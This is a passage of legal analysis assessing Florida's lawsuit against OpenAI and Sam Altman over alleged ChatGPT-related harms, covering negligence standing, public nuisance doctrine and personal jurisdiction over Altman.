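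Florida's fight with the tobacco industry suggests it is uncertain whether the attorney general can sue in negligence for harm to the whole population. In 1994 the legislature passed a law allowing the state to recover the Medicaid costs of treating smokers, which it would have needed less if the attorney general could already bring such a suit. The Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law two years later but rejected a provision that would have kept the companies from learning which patients were involved. OpenAI could use that decision to demand the names of the Floridians whom ChatGPT allegedly harmed.

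This is probably the weakest part of the state's case on suicide. A judge could dismiss the negligence and product claims on this ground without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

### Can a chatbot be a public nuisance?

Public nuisance law began as a way to deal with problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. One statute the state cites, section 60.05, lets the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance, but it refers to the "building or ground" where the nuisance exists. The statute was plainly written for places, so the state may need to rely on judge-made nuisance law instead.

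Florida's courts have been wary of extending nuisance law to products. In 2001 an appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun manufacturers. The county had asked for safer gun designs and a declaration that the companies' business methods were a nuisance. The court saw this as an attempt to have judges, rather than the legislature, regulate guns.

The state can distinguish that case because a gunmaker loses control of a gun when it sells it, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it quickly. Florida has also had some success with nuisance claims over products. Its opioid suit, which included one, reached trial against Walgreens in 2022 before the company settled for $683 million. The settlement set no precedent, though, so the case doesn't show that an appeals court would have accepted the claim.

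OpenAI can also argue that regulation is the legislature's job. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025 that would have let parents see their children's chatbot conversations, but Rinkerman notes that Florida had not put it into effect by the time of the lawsuit. A judge might hesitate to impose by injunction rules that lawmakers had not enacted. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, still expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a "playbook" and show lawmakers what they might prohibit.

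For a nuisance claim, the state would have to show widespread harm to Florida's public, but it would not have to prove what caused a particular suicide. Enneking's suicide alone is weak evidence of widespread harm.

### Could Altman be personally liable?

In Florida, a company executive is generally liable only for wrongs that he personally committed or took part in. The state alleges that Sam Altman chose which features to release and personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. If true, he took part in a release decision, but the rushed testing is only weakly connected to the suicides.

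The state must first show that a Florida court has jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California. A Florida Supreme Court precedent, *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), strongly favors Altman. A woman attacked while working at a Florida convenience store sued the Texas-based chief executive of the company that owned it, blaming his decisions about security. The court held that he could not be sued in Florida for work he had done elsewhere for the company.

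That protection does not cover fraud or other intentional misconduct, but the fraud count is the only one that does not name Altman. The state could still rely on the deception count, but it would need evidence that he personally made or approved misleading statements aimed at Floridians.

The founders in *Garcia* raised a similar objection. Garcia conceded that the usual rules did not give the court power over them. She argued instead that the founders and their company were effectively the same. To prove this, she would have to show that they dominated the company completely and misused its separate legal form. Rinkerman summarizes Conway as finding jurisdiction appropriate, but Conway was more cautious. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence and allowed the founders to object again afterwards.

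That approach would be difficult against Altman. OpenAI's board briefly removed him in 2023, so it is hard to describe the company as merely an extension of him. The state's long account of his character and career may interest a jury, but it would not help Florida bring him before a jury unless it connects his own decisions to people in the state.
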